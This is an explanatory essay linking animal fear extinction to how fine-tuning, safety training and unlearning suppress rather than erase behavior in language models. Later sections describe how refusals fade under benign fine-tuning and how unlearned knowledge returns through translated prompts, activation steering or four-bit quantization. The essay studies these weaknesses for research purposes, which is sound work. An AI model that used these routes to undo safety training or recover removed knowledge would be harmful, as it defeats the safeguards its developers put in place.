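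Some evidence suggests that extinction acts on the original fear cells. Zuniga and colleagues found that it changed the activity of many genes in the fear ensemble. It is unclear whether those changes weaken the memory or only accompany its suppression, and the researchers compared just two samples, pooled from six mice. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) reviews more direct experiments. In one, the original fear cells contributed to the extinction of an old fear. In another, activating engram cells in the dentate gyrus during extinction improved extinction and prevented renewal. Both results would make sense if extinction rewrites a memory while it is active. They could also occur if the fear memory has to be active for the absence of a shock to be surprising, and the surprise then drives learning in other cells.

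The most suggestive behavioral evidence comes from varying how soon extinction follows conditioning. Learning strengthens connections between neurons, and in the laboratory this strengthening is easier to reverse soon after it happens. Myers, Ressler and Davis (2006), in *Different Mechanisms of Fear Extinction Dependent on Length of Time Since Fear Acquisition*, reasoned that early extinction might undo fear learning while later extinction only opposes it. Rats that underwent extinction 24 to 72 hours after conditioning showed moderate to strong renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, while those that underwent it 10 minutes to an hour after conditioning showed little or none.

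Early extinction does not always work so well. In the same year, Maren and Chang reported in *Recent Fear Is Resistant to Extinction* that extinction trials given minutes after conditioning reduced rats' fear, but the fear was back the next day. Extinction a day after conditioning had a lasting effect. The results may differ because rats still agitated by recent shocks learn poorly from extinction, so the outcome would depend on how severe the conditioning was. Early extinction may sometimes erase part of a fear, but a short delay alone does not guarantee it.

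## Fine-tuning in networks: behavior changes fast, representations slowly

Researchers cannot easily determine whether extinction weakens the original fear in animals, because they can tag and test only some of the cells involved. In an artificial network, they can record every unit and weight throughout training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this access in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* to track a behavior as fine-tuning removed it. Their networks stopped producing the behavior long before they lost the representations behind it.

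### An artificial grammar with half its rules deleted

Nobody knows exactly what structure a network has learned from ordinary text, so Luo and colleagues generated text from an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model, which builds each sequence as a tree. One symbol at the top expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 at the bottom. The network receives only these 16 tokens. The symbols above them are hidden, just as the label "noun phrase" doesn't appear in a sentence that contains one.

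Each level has 24 possible symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol had six expansion rules. These rules work like synonyms. A symbol A might become BC or DE, and the generator picks one at random. No pair belongs to more than one symbol, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the tree that produced them.

Luo and colleagues trained small language models, with about 12.6 million weights, to predict the next token in sequences from the full grammar. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences from the reduced grammar, with no special penalty for using the deleted rules.

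They tracked three things during this fine-tuning:

- **Output.** They had the network write 8,192 sequences at a time and counted how often it used deleted rules. Before fine-tuning, the share was about one half.
- **Representation.** They took a sequence written with kept rules, replaced one rule with a deleted synonym, and compared the network's internal activity for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the network still treats them as the same symbol. Substituting a different symbol showed how low the similarity would be if it did not.
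- **Prediction in context.** They gave the network sequences in which 11 of the 15 rules were deleted ones, but the four leading to the last token were kept ones. To predict that token well, the network had to work out what the deleted rules stood for.

The share of deleted rules in the output fell from about half to near zero. The similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps. In-context prediction stayed near optimal for about as long, then worsened as the similarity fell. For a long stretch of training, the network could still recognize the deleted rules in its input but rarely produced them.

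Suppression started with the rules that produce the tokens and moved up the tree. The time needed to suppress a level grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level. With three rules kept, the top level (ℓ = 4) should take about five times as long as the bottom level (ℓ = 1). Rules higher in the tree have a weaker statistical link to any one token, so each training step gives a weaker signal to change them.

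Luo and colleagues derived this relation from a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed. The derivation is justified only for the bottom level, and they don't know why the relation also fits the higher ones. When they held the features fixed in an approximation of the real network, the higher levels took longer to suppress. So some internal features change during the fast phase, even though the network still groups the deleted rules with their synonyms.

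In a test that resembles renewal, they gave a fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence from the full grammar, in which about half the rules were deleted ones, and let it write the rest. It used kept rules almost entirely. A rat often recovers its fear outside the extinction chamber, but here an unfamiliar context full of deleted rules did not bring them back. Fine-tuning seems to have changed what the network writes across contexts, rather than only in the fine-tuning context.

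### A steady push and accumulated noise

The two changes depend differently on the learning rate, η. Luo and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step so that a weight moves by roughly η however steep the slope. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if every step goes in the same direction, but only about η√t if the directions are random, because most of the steps cancel. After 10,000 steps, these distances are 10,000η and 100η.

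Suppose a change occurs once the weights have moved a distance d. The number of steps needed is then

steady push: t = d/η

accumulated noise: t = d²/η²

Reducing the learning rate tenfold makes suppression take 10 times as long and the loss of representations 100 times as long. If suppression originally took 1,000 steps and the loss of representations took 100,000, they would now take 10,000 and 10 million. The loss of representations would then take 1,000 times as long as suppression, up from 100 times.

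Luo and colleagues tested this with three learning rates covering a tenfold range. The curves for deleted rules in the output lined up when they multiplied time by the learning rate, while those for representations lined up when they multiplied time by the square of the learning rate. One would expect this if a consistent gradient suppresses the output and random variation between training batches slowly wears away the representations.

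Luo and colleagues also tested whether the representations fade because training keeps pushing the deleted rules down long after the network has stopped using them, and found that this was not the cause. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token once its probability fell below about 1/3,000 of the most probable token's. The deleted rules then leveled off at a low rate in the output, but the representations faded on the same schedule as before.

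The Rescorla–Wagner rule also predicts that long enough extinction erases an association, but in that rule the erasure comes from correcting prediction errors. In these networks, the erosion continued after the relevant errors had mostly disappeared.

If drift in the weights destroys the representations, then speeding up or restraining that drift should change how long they last. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, made the representations disappear sooner when it was strong enough to act before the noise did. Pulling the weights toward their original values made the representations last longer, and a strong enough pull kept them intact for the whole run. Neither changed the speed of the initial suppression. Evidently, the network can stop using the deleted rules after a change in its weights that is too small to disturb its representations of them.

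### English, French and the shrinking advantage in relearning

To see whether the pattern holds for natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a model of about 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. This fine-tuning left out French but did not target it, unlike the method that Lee, Foote and colleagues used on Korean.

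The model's French output fell rapidly, well before step 100. To measure its representations, the study compared its internal activity for French sentences and for the same sentences with the words shuffled. A model that can process French should tell these apart, and this one began to lose the distinction only after about 100 steps. Its ability to use French context to predict an English continuation also outlasted its French output. Results were similar with fine-tuning on French alone, and with English and Turkish, which share less structure than English and French.

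The gap was much smaller than in the artificial grammar. The representations also faded without weight decay, so weight decay was not necessary for the fading. But Luo and colleagues used only one fine-tuning learning rate for these models, and most of the evidence that noise causes the slow change comes from the grammar.

Relearning speed is another measure of what the network retained. In the grammar experiment, the researchers stopped fine-tuning at various points, retrained the network on the full grammar, and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules it used at a given level. When they stopped after the fast change but before the slow one, the network relearned the top three levels much faster than a new network learned them. This advantage shrank as fine-tuning went on. At the latest stopping point, the network relearned only the top level faster than a new network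 learned it, and took longer on the other three.

The fine-tuned network took longer than a new network to learn the bottom level at every starting point. The new network needed very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first had to undo the suppression. These results come from a single run, but they show a problem with using savings to measure a trace. Relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because further fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slower relearning can therefore result from stronger suppression as well as from a weaker trace.

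For French, a model trained only on English is a better control than a network starting from random weights. The English-only model learned French faster than the random network, so some of the savings measured against the random network would have come from knowing English. After 100 steps of English fine-tuning, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as long as the English-only model needed to learn French for the first time, so it had almost no savings left and its French was close to erased.

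Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing code-writing models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single formatting style, such as indenting with four spaces. Here they found the separation only "in limited cases". How widely the pattern holds in large pretrained models is still unknown.

### How much of a response safety fine-tuning changes

Most safety fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, the initial training on a large body of general text. If Luo and colleagues' account applies to safety fine-tuning, this training should reduce harmful output but leave most of the underlying knowledge intact.

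The change in output can be remarkably small. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of two models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which had only been through pretraining. They took harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and measured how much each pair of models disagreed about every token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

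D = Σ P(token) × ln[P(token) ÷ Q(token)]

Here P is the probability from the safety-trained model, Q is the probability from the base model, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the only possible tokens are one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.2, then D ≈ 1.54. If, later in the answer, there are again two possible tokens and the safety-trained model gives one of them a probability of 0.55 while the base model gives it 0.50, then D ≈ 0.005. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer.

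The opening words of a response matter because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has started one. The safety-trained Llama model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made the base model start with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making a few opening words more likely.

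Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. People who write example responses for training rarely begin with harmful advice and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model produces, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it rarely penalizes a harmful continuation.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why a model should learn more from the first words of a refusal than from later ones. When a model is trained to predict a token, the gradient that raises the token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A surprising first word with p = 0.02 produces a gradient of 0.98, while a later word with p = 0.9 produces only 0.1. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token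 rose sharply after the first few words of a refusal, but only to around 0.5, well short of the near-certainty that the paper's theorem assumes. The models should therefore still learn something from the later words, though less than from the first few.

Two papers show that this shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on preferred and rejected responses with a staged version. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version raised the average suppression of unsafe text from 3.3 to 9.0, on a scale based on the models' token probabilities. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment.

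"Shallow" here refers to a token's position in the response, not to depth inside the network. Qi and colleagues compared only outputs, so their result fits the fast change in Luo and colleagues' experiments but doesn't show what happened to the representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal activity become clearer further into a harmful response, when researchers read them at special marker tokens. A model's output can therefore change mainly at the start of a response while its internal activity still shows signs of harmfulness later on.

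### The pull back toward pretraining

Later fine-tuning can weaken safety training, even when the new data are harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to "elasticity", a model's tendency to return to the behavior learned in pretraining.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive movie reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews initially wrote the most positive text, but after the negative reviews they wrote less positive text than the others. The decline was rapid at first and then slowed, which the researchers interpret as a quick return to the pretrained state followed by resistance to leaving it. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe conversations. The pattern was stronger in larger models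 and in models pretrained on more data.

Their theory compares the datasets to springs joined end to end. A stiff spring stretches less than a loose one under the same force, and a large dataset acts like a stiff spring:

size of dataset 1 × change in fit to dataset 1 ≈ size of dataset 2 × change in fit to dataset 2

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, further fine-tuning should disturb the model's fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. This number is only a rough guide, because the theorem treats a model as compressing all its datasets together, while real training works through them in sequence. Ji and colleagues also say that they have not tested elasticity systematically across the whole course of pretraining and alignment. Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, since *Continual Safety Alignment via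 Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that individual training examples differ in how strongly they trigger the return to pretrained behavior.

Huang, Chen and Dong's *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirmed the effect in newer models and found that it works in both directions. Models fine-tuned to behave badly also returned quickly to normal when trained on harmless responses, so rebound is not a weakness specific to safety training.

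In their theory, the strength of the rebound depends on how narrow the learned behavior is. In the simplest case, narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. If every refusal starts with the same token, the sum is 1² = 1. If refusals start with ten different tokens equally often, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the pull away from refusing is a tenth as strong. Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on sets of refusals that ranged from a fixed template to many different styles. Among models that started out equally safe, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. The stock phrases that Qi and colleagues found may be one reason some safety training is easy to reverse.

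Huang and colleagues repeated the original fine-tuning on models that had received different amounts of it and whose scores had since returned to roughly the pretrained level. The models that had received more fine-tuning the first time responded faster. A pull toward pretraining does not explain this difference, which shows that some effect of the earlier training remained after the scores returned to baseline.

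### Recognizing harm without refusing

Refusal is a learned behavior that later training can suppress. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. These models might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or they might still distinguish them but refuse less often.

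To tell these apart, Cao and colleagues used linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. They trained the probes to recognize harmful requests in the original chat models, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes' separation between harmful and harmless requests was 0.97 to 1.13 times the original in every version. At the last token before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, while the others kept 0.87. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

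This looks much like the early phase in Luo and colleagues' networks, when information survived after the behavior that depended on it had weakened. But the recognition of harm was not perfectly intact. For requests from sources not used to train the probes, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request. Each fine-tuning run also lasted only 200 steps, which may have been too short for any slow loss of representations to appear.

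Some evidence also suggests that refusals can return when researchers remove the effects of later training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) examines models that had become less safe as they learned to reason. Removing the neurons responsible for the later ability made the models safer without adding new weights. We would expect this result if the new learning had suppressed the safe behavior rather than erased it.

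Traces of earlier harmful training also seem to survive safety training. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that refused equally often but had different histories. Models exposed to harmful examples before safety training responded differently to the same later training. The number of hazardous concepts readable from their internal activity was also generally slightly higher. In the model size with the largest difference, it averaged about 0.1 extra concepts among the 20 examined at each point.

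How much suppressed behavior remains after fine-tuning also depends on pretraining. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models pretrained on the same kinds of data in different orders all wrote well-behaved text after fine-tuning, but targeted prompts drew more misaligned responses from some than from others.

Whether fine-tuning appears to leave representations intact depends on how researchers measure them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared a one-billion-weight model's internal activity before and after several kinds of training. After safety training, the activity in a late layer still pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.98. The similarity was only 0.71 when measured with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into a small number of active features from a large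 dictionary.

A small shift in overall activity can switch some features on or off, so the lower number may not mean the network has lost knowledge. The dictionary also came from the model before fine-tuning, so it may describe activity after fine-tuning less accurately. But the result is a good reason not to conclude from one high similarity score that nothing inside the network has changed.

### Information that a network may not use

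A probe can find information that the network does not use. For example, a probe may be able to read the length of a request from a model's internal activity even if length has no influence on whether the model refuses. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that the activity they measured causes a model to refuse or comply. If the surviving information does not affect the network's behavior, it is weak evidence that the old learning still works.

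Luo and colleagues' test of prediction in context answers this objection for the artificial grammar. The network itself, rather than an outside classifier, has to interpret the deleted rules to make full use of the context when predicting the last token. Its predictions stayed close to the best possible while its output contained almost no deleted rules, but got worse when the representations changed. The network was therefore still using its representations of the deleted rules.

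This shows that the network could still interpret the rules, but not that it had kept its old tendency to write them. Fine-tuning may have overwritten that tendency while leaving the knowledge intact, which would explain why the network did not start writing the rules again when its context was full of deleted ones. The distinction also matters for safety training, because a model can keep the knowledge needed for a harmful answer after becoming much less likely to give one.

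A comparable test for refusals would be to ask a model that no longer refuses a harmful request whether that request is harmful. A correct answer would show that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it no longer refuses the harmful ones.

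## Return without retraining on the original material

An extinguished fear can return in a rat that has had no further shocks. Bouton explains spontaneous recovery by treating the passage of time as a change of context. This makes sense for an animal, because its brain stays active between extinction and the test, and its surroundings change too. The weights of a stored network do not change with time. If someone loads the network a year later and gives it the same input on the same software, it will calculate the same probabilities as before. Time alone therefore cannot cause spontaneous recovery in the strict sense in a stored network, and a lost response can return only if the weights or the input change.

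### Old facts that return during unrelated training

The closest match to spontaneous recovery comes from further training on other material. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on biographies of 4,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each kind of fact, the researchers randomly split the possible answers in half, using one half for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 in set B.

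Once the network recalled all these facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed to 12% before the network had learned half of the new facts. Recall of A partly recovered as the network learned the rest, then slowly declined, while recall of B changed little. In a version with the extra processing layers that most language models have, recall of A fell to 53%, climbed back to 93%, and later declined to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly, without collapsing or recovering.

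The new biographies could not have taught the network anything about the people in A, so the recovered answers must have survived the collapse. Even at the lowest point, the network ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the questions about A. A person's name still led the network to favor the right answer over similar ones, but a general preference for the new answers outweighed this effect. The collapse therefore seems closer to suppression than to a loss of access, which is what Palit and colleagues call it.

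### A shared shift and fact-specific drift

To explain the collapse, recovery and decline, Palit and colleagues built a simpler network that links keys to answers. A key represents what a question is about:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part

α sets how much the keys have in common. Keys for the biographies overlap because questions about the same attribute, such as birthplace, have a similar form. The network's first layer turns the key into a hidden state, a normalization step rescales this state to a fixed length, and the last layer turns the result into a probability for each answer.

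At the start of fine-tuning, the network spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers, although the right answers are all in B's half. Its errors therefore have a common part, and correcting them pushes probability toward B's half. Each correction also moves the hidden state of every other fact with a similar key. Since all the keys share a part, all the old facts move in the same direction:

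speed of the shared shift ≈ α × average error on the new facts

This shift favors B's answers over A's, and normalization makes the effect worse. Suppose the individual part of a hidden state has length 1, and the shift adds a part of length 1 at right angles to it. The total length is then √2, so rescaling the state to length 1 shrinks the individual part to about 0.71. In the simple network, the individual parts shrank by about a third.

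Normalization also explains the recovery. Whether the shift grows or shrinks depends on the sign of

σ × g(shared) − s × g(individual)

where s is the length of the shift and σ is the length of the individual parts. Each g measures how strongly that part of a new fact's hidden state favors the right answer over the network's current prediction. Early in fine-tuning, the shared part helps and the individual parts point to wrong answers, so g(shared) is positive, g(individual) is negative, and the shift grows. Once the network has learned to answer from B's half, the shared part cannot help it choose among those answers, and g(shared) falls to about zero. When the individual parts start to point to the right answers, g(individual) turns positive. Shrinking those parts now makes the predictions worse, so gradient descent reduces the shift. The old facts moved together and kept their positions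 relative to one another, so reducing the shift brings many of them back.

The lasting damage comes from the individual parts of the keys. These overlap slightly and at random, so each new fact also pushes each old fact a little in its own direction. These small movements accumulate because nothing in the equations reverses them. When the simple network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

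In the simple network, recall of A collapsed and then recovered only when the keys overlapped, the new answers were concentrated in one half, and the network used normalization. With less overlap, or with new answers from both halves, the network forgot gradually. Without normalization, recall of A collapsed and never recovered.

Palit and colleagues also removed the shared shift directly. In the simple network, they deleted the part of the weight change that acts on the shared part of the keys. When recall of A was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to only 91%, because the drift had also done some damage by then. In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the output scores for A's facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Blocking the shared shift throughout training prevented the collapse in the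 simple network, but after 5,000 steps recall of A was 45%, compared with 51% without blocking.

The recovery also did not start after a fixed amount of training. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the transformer's lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but each time the network had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. With only 125 new people instead of 500, the lowest point came when it had learned 89% of them. In the simple network, the shift peaks when the individual parts begin to favor the right answers, and the accuracy at that moment depends on the number of new facts, which may explain why the percentage varies.

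Luo and colleagues also found a fast change that hides old learning and a slow one that destroys it, but the deleted grammar rules did not return in their networks. The rules probably stayed suppressed because using them would have raised the loss throughout fine-tuning, so training never reversed the suppression.

### The same collapse in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts from its pretraining, such as which company makes a product, and fine-tuned the model on new facts with different answers. One run used facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and another used facts about real products and their manufacturers.

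| New facts | Training step | New facts recalled | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% |

Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts fell sharply and then partly recovered, but at step 400 it was only ten percentage points higher than at step 80. When the new facts were about real products, recall kept falling, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the information in the names. A type of product hints at a type of manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping the model choose an answer, and training never removes it. They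 note that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

The last column shows the effect of editing the weights. For each weight matrix in the model's main layers, the researchers found the single direction that accounted for the largest share of the change during fine-tuning, and undid the change along it. That direction typically accounted for only about 15% of the change, measured by squared size. The edit restored many old facts in both runs, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edited model also lost some of the new facts, but it recalled more of the old ones than a return to an earlier stage of training would explain. It recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new product facts. During ordinary training, the model recalled only 72% of the old facts when it had learned the same share of the new ones.

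Much of what OLMo seemed to forget was therefore still in its weights, but little of it returned without intervention. Palit and colleagues expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data than in their simple network.

Besides the role of time, this differs from spontaneous recovery in how the old behavior was suppressed. In an extinction experiment, a rat repeatedly hears the tone without a shock, but nobody trained these networks to stop giving the old answers. A better animal comparison would be a response that fades while the animal learns about other cues and returns as it masters them. Palit and colleagues mention human experiments in which associations hidden by interference returned after the interference stopped, but in their own networks the old facts returned while the interfering training continued.

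### Extinction and renewal within one text

Language models also have a short-term memory of the text they are processing, which they can use without any change to their weights. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) tested whether associations in this memory can be extinguished and then recover. The closest equivalent to elapsed time in these experiments is the number of tokens between extinction and the test. Those tokens are also new input, so they are only loosely comparable to the time an animal spends waiting in its cage.

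Most language models use softmax attention, which keeps a record of every earlier token and gives the most weight to those that best match the current one. Simplified versions, known as linear attention, compress all the earlier tokens into a single table of numbers, S. One of them, DeltaNet, updates the table like this:

change in S = β × key × (value − value predicted from S)

Qiao shows that this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the key as the CS and the value as the US.

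A memory of this kind should not recover by itself. Suppose extinction lowers the response to a cue from 1.0 to 0.03. The table now stores the same association as for a cue that only ever reached 0.03, and has no separate record of the earlier strength. Updates for later tokens whose keys do not overlap with the cue's key leave the response at 0.03. Adding gradual forgetting to the rule can only lower the response further. For the response to return, the system needs a second record of the original association or a context signal that changes how it responds.

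Qiao tested whether an extinguished response returns without retraining in small models with one or two attention layers. The models had learned to form associations in general, but had not been trained on conditioning experiments. In two-layer DeltaNet, the extinguished response appeared to rise by 8.11% of its original strength. However, some of the tests came later in the sequence than any position used in training. The models also had a general bias toward the recent outcome, even for new cues, and this bias changed over time. When Qiao controlled for both problems in 60 models with several kinds of attention, the largest average rise was 0.29%, in softmax attention rather than DeltaNet.

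Qiao ran formal tests of whether any recovery stayed below 5%, and 20 of 21 settings passed. This is weaker evidence against recovery than it looks, because many of the models had little to recover. In one experiment, extinction reduced the response of one-layer DeltaNet by only 13.9%. Extinction lowered the response by at least 10% in only six of the 21 settings, and the one setting that failed was among those six. It failed mainly because of a single model.

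Qiao found other exceptions after filling the gap with blank tokens or with cues that had no outcome. Half of the tests on two-layer models with simple cues then exceeded the 5% limit. In a follow-up with stronger extinction, six one-layer DeltaNet models ended 12.4% above their control after a run of blank tokens. In trained models, later keys overlap with the extinguished one. The argument against recovery assumes that they do not, so the overlap might explain some of these results.

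To test for renewal, Qiao paired a cue with an outcome alongside one context token, extinguished the association alongside another, and then tested the cue with the original token. Softmax attention showed strong renewal, scoring 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two. After extinction, the model still has a record of the original pairing, and restoring the original context makes that record a better match. This explanation is close to Bouton's account of renewal in animals.

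Of 21 models with DeltaNet-like rules, 18 showed no renewal on the same measure. The three exceptions were among the models with the strongest extinction, which had the most suppressed behavior to recover. Two of the three had very high scores, 85.8% and 62.4%.

Qiao's measure also leaves out the renewal that a single memory state can produce when the context is one of its cues. The measure subtracts the effect of the context on a new cue from its effect on the extinguished one. In the earlier Rescorla–Wagner example, extinction left the tone at 0.5 and the chamber at −0.5. Moving to a neutral chamber raises the response to the tone from 0 to 0.5 and the response to a new cue from −0.5 to 0. The score would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though the response to the tone had returned.

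### New wording and new languages

These experiments concern a model's memory of the text it is currently processing. Changing the input can also bring out material that training seemed to remove from a model's weights. Palit and colleagues credit Kotha and colleagues (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seems to have lost in fine-tuning. Researchers have since tested unlearning by asking questions in a different language.

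Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, covered 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned models on facts, unlearned some of them in one language, and asked about them in others. For comparison, they trained models without those facts. Their measure of what remained was

R = (unlearned − never trained) ÷ (fine-tuned − never trained)

where each term is the probability that a model gives to the right answer. If these probabilities are 0.3 for the unlearned model, 0.1 for the one never trained on the fact and 0.9 for the fine-tuned one, then R = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A quarter of the advantage from training remains.

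In fewer than 20% of the other combinations of question and answer language, the model lost the facts as thoroughly as it did in the language used for unlearning. In one example, the researchers used Hindi questions written in the Roman alphabet to make the model unlearn a fact. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

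Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught a model facts about fictional authors in English, then trained it to forget some of them in different languages. Its score on English questions about those facts started at 93 and fell by 90 points after unlearning in English, but by only 17 after unlearning in German. However, the model scored only 11 on the German questions before unlearning, so unlearning in German had few correct answers to suppress. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that unlearning mostly stayed within one language, although some carried over between similar languages, such as English and French.

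Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning changed the early layers little and mostly affected later layers, which turn internal representations into words of a particular language. They then shifted the model's internal activity along one fixed direction, calculated by comparing the model before and after unlearning. This recovered 50% of the lost knowledge in one model and 90% in another, without changing any weights. The procedure is similar to stimulating an engram directly. Although the direction came partly from the original model, a single direction is unlikely to contain the separate answers to dozens of questions, so most of that information must have remained in the unlearned model.

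In a renewal experiment, the rat hears the same tone in every chamber, but translating a question changes the input. An answer that returns in another language may therefore be less like renewal than like a rat's remaining fear of a second tone after its fear of the first has been extinguished. A closer test of renewal would keep the question the same and change only the surrounding text. Luo and colleagues did something similar with their artificial grammar, and the deleted rules did not return.

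### Rounding the weights

Companies often compress language models by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, such as 16 for four-bit quantization or 256 for eight-bit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. They tested several unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. The full-precision models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, compared with 83% after four-bit quantization. Eight-bit quantization made little difference.

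In one case, they unlearned the Harry Potter novels and scored how closely the model could reproduce passages:

| Model | Full precision | Four-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

The retrained model serves as a control. Rounding did not improve its score, so rounding does not add knowledge of the novels or make passages easier to guess. The recovered text must have come from information still in the unlearned model.

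Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by the size of the rounding steps:

step size = largest weight ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

If the largest weight is 200, the rounded values are 25 apart with four bits and about 1.56 apart with eight. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. Four-bit rounding turns both numbers into 25, so the change disappears. Eight-bit rounding gives about 29.7 and 32.8, which roughly preserves the change. Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities usually make very small changes to its weights, so four-bit rounding can return the model almost to its original state. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after standard unlearning, more than 99.9% of weights round to the same four-bit value as before.

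Another explanation, proposed by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, is that unlearning finds weights that produce forgetting only within a narrow range, so any small disturbance can undo it. On a set of news articles, the average share of knowledge that unlearned models kept rose from about 13% to 54% after four-bit rounding. Such fragility could contribute, but by itself it doesn't explain why the disturbed model recovers the original answers rather than producing new errors. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error to the weights would help separate the two explanations. Noise should restore the answers if forgetting is merely fragile, but be much less effective if recovery depends on rounding the weights back to their old values.

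Some newer unlearning methods better resist recovery when the weights are rounded. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after four-bit or eight-bit rounding. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit rounding raised one measure of remembered news articles by 9.43 points to 28.80, still below the 35.35 of a model retrained without the articles. Passing this test doesn't prove erasure, because a larger change to the weights can survive rounding and still only suppress the original learning.

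Recovery through rounding resembles the old idea that spontaneous recovery happens because extinction learning fades faster than the original fear. Rounding the network's weights removes the later learning but leaves most of the earlier learning. In rats, however, a reminder of extinction can reduce the recovered fear, so the extinction memory must still exist. Silencing the nucleus reuniens may be a closer comparison, because it also brings fear back by interfering with what normally suppresses it. But silencing it disables a circuit and leaves the extinction memory in place, whereas rounding cancels the unlearning across nearly all of the network's weights.

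## Relearning faster than first learning

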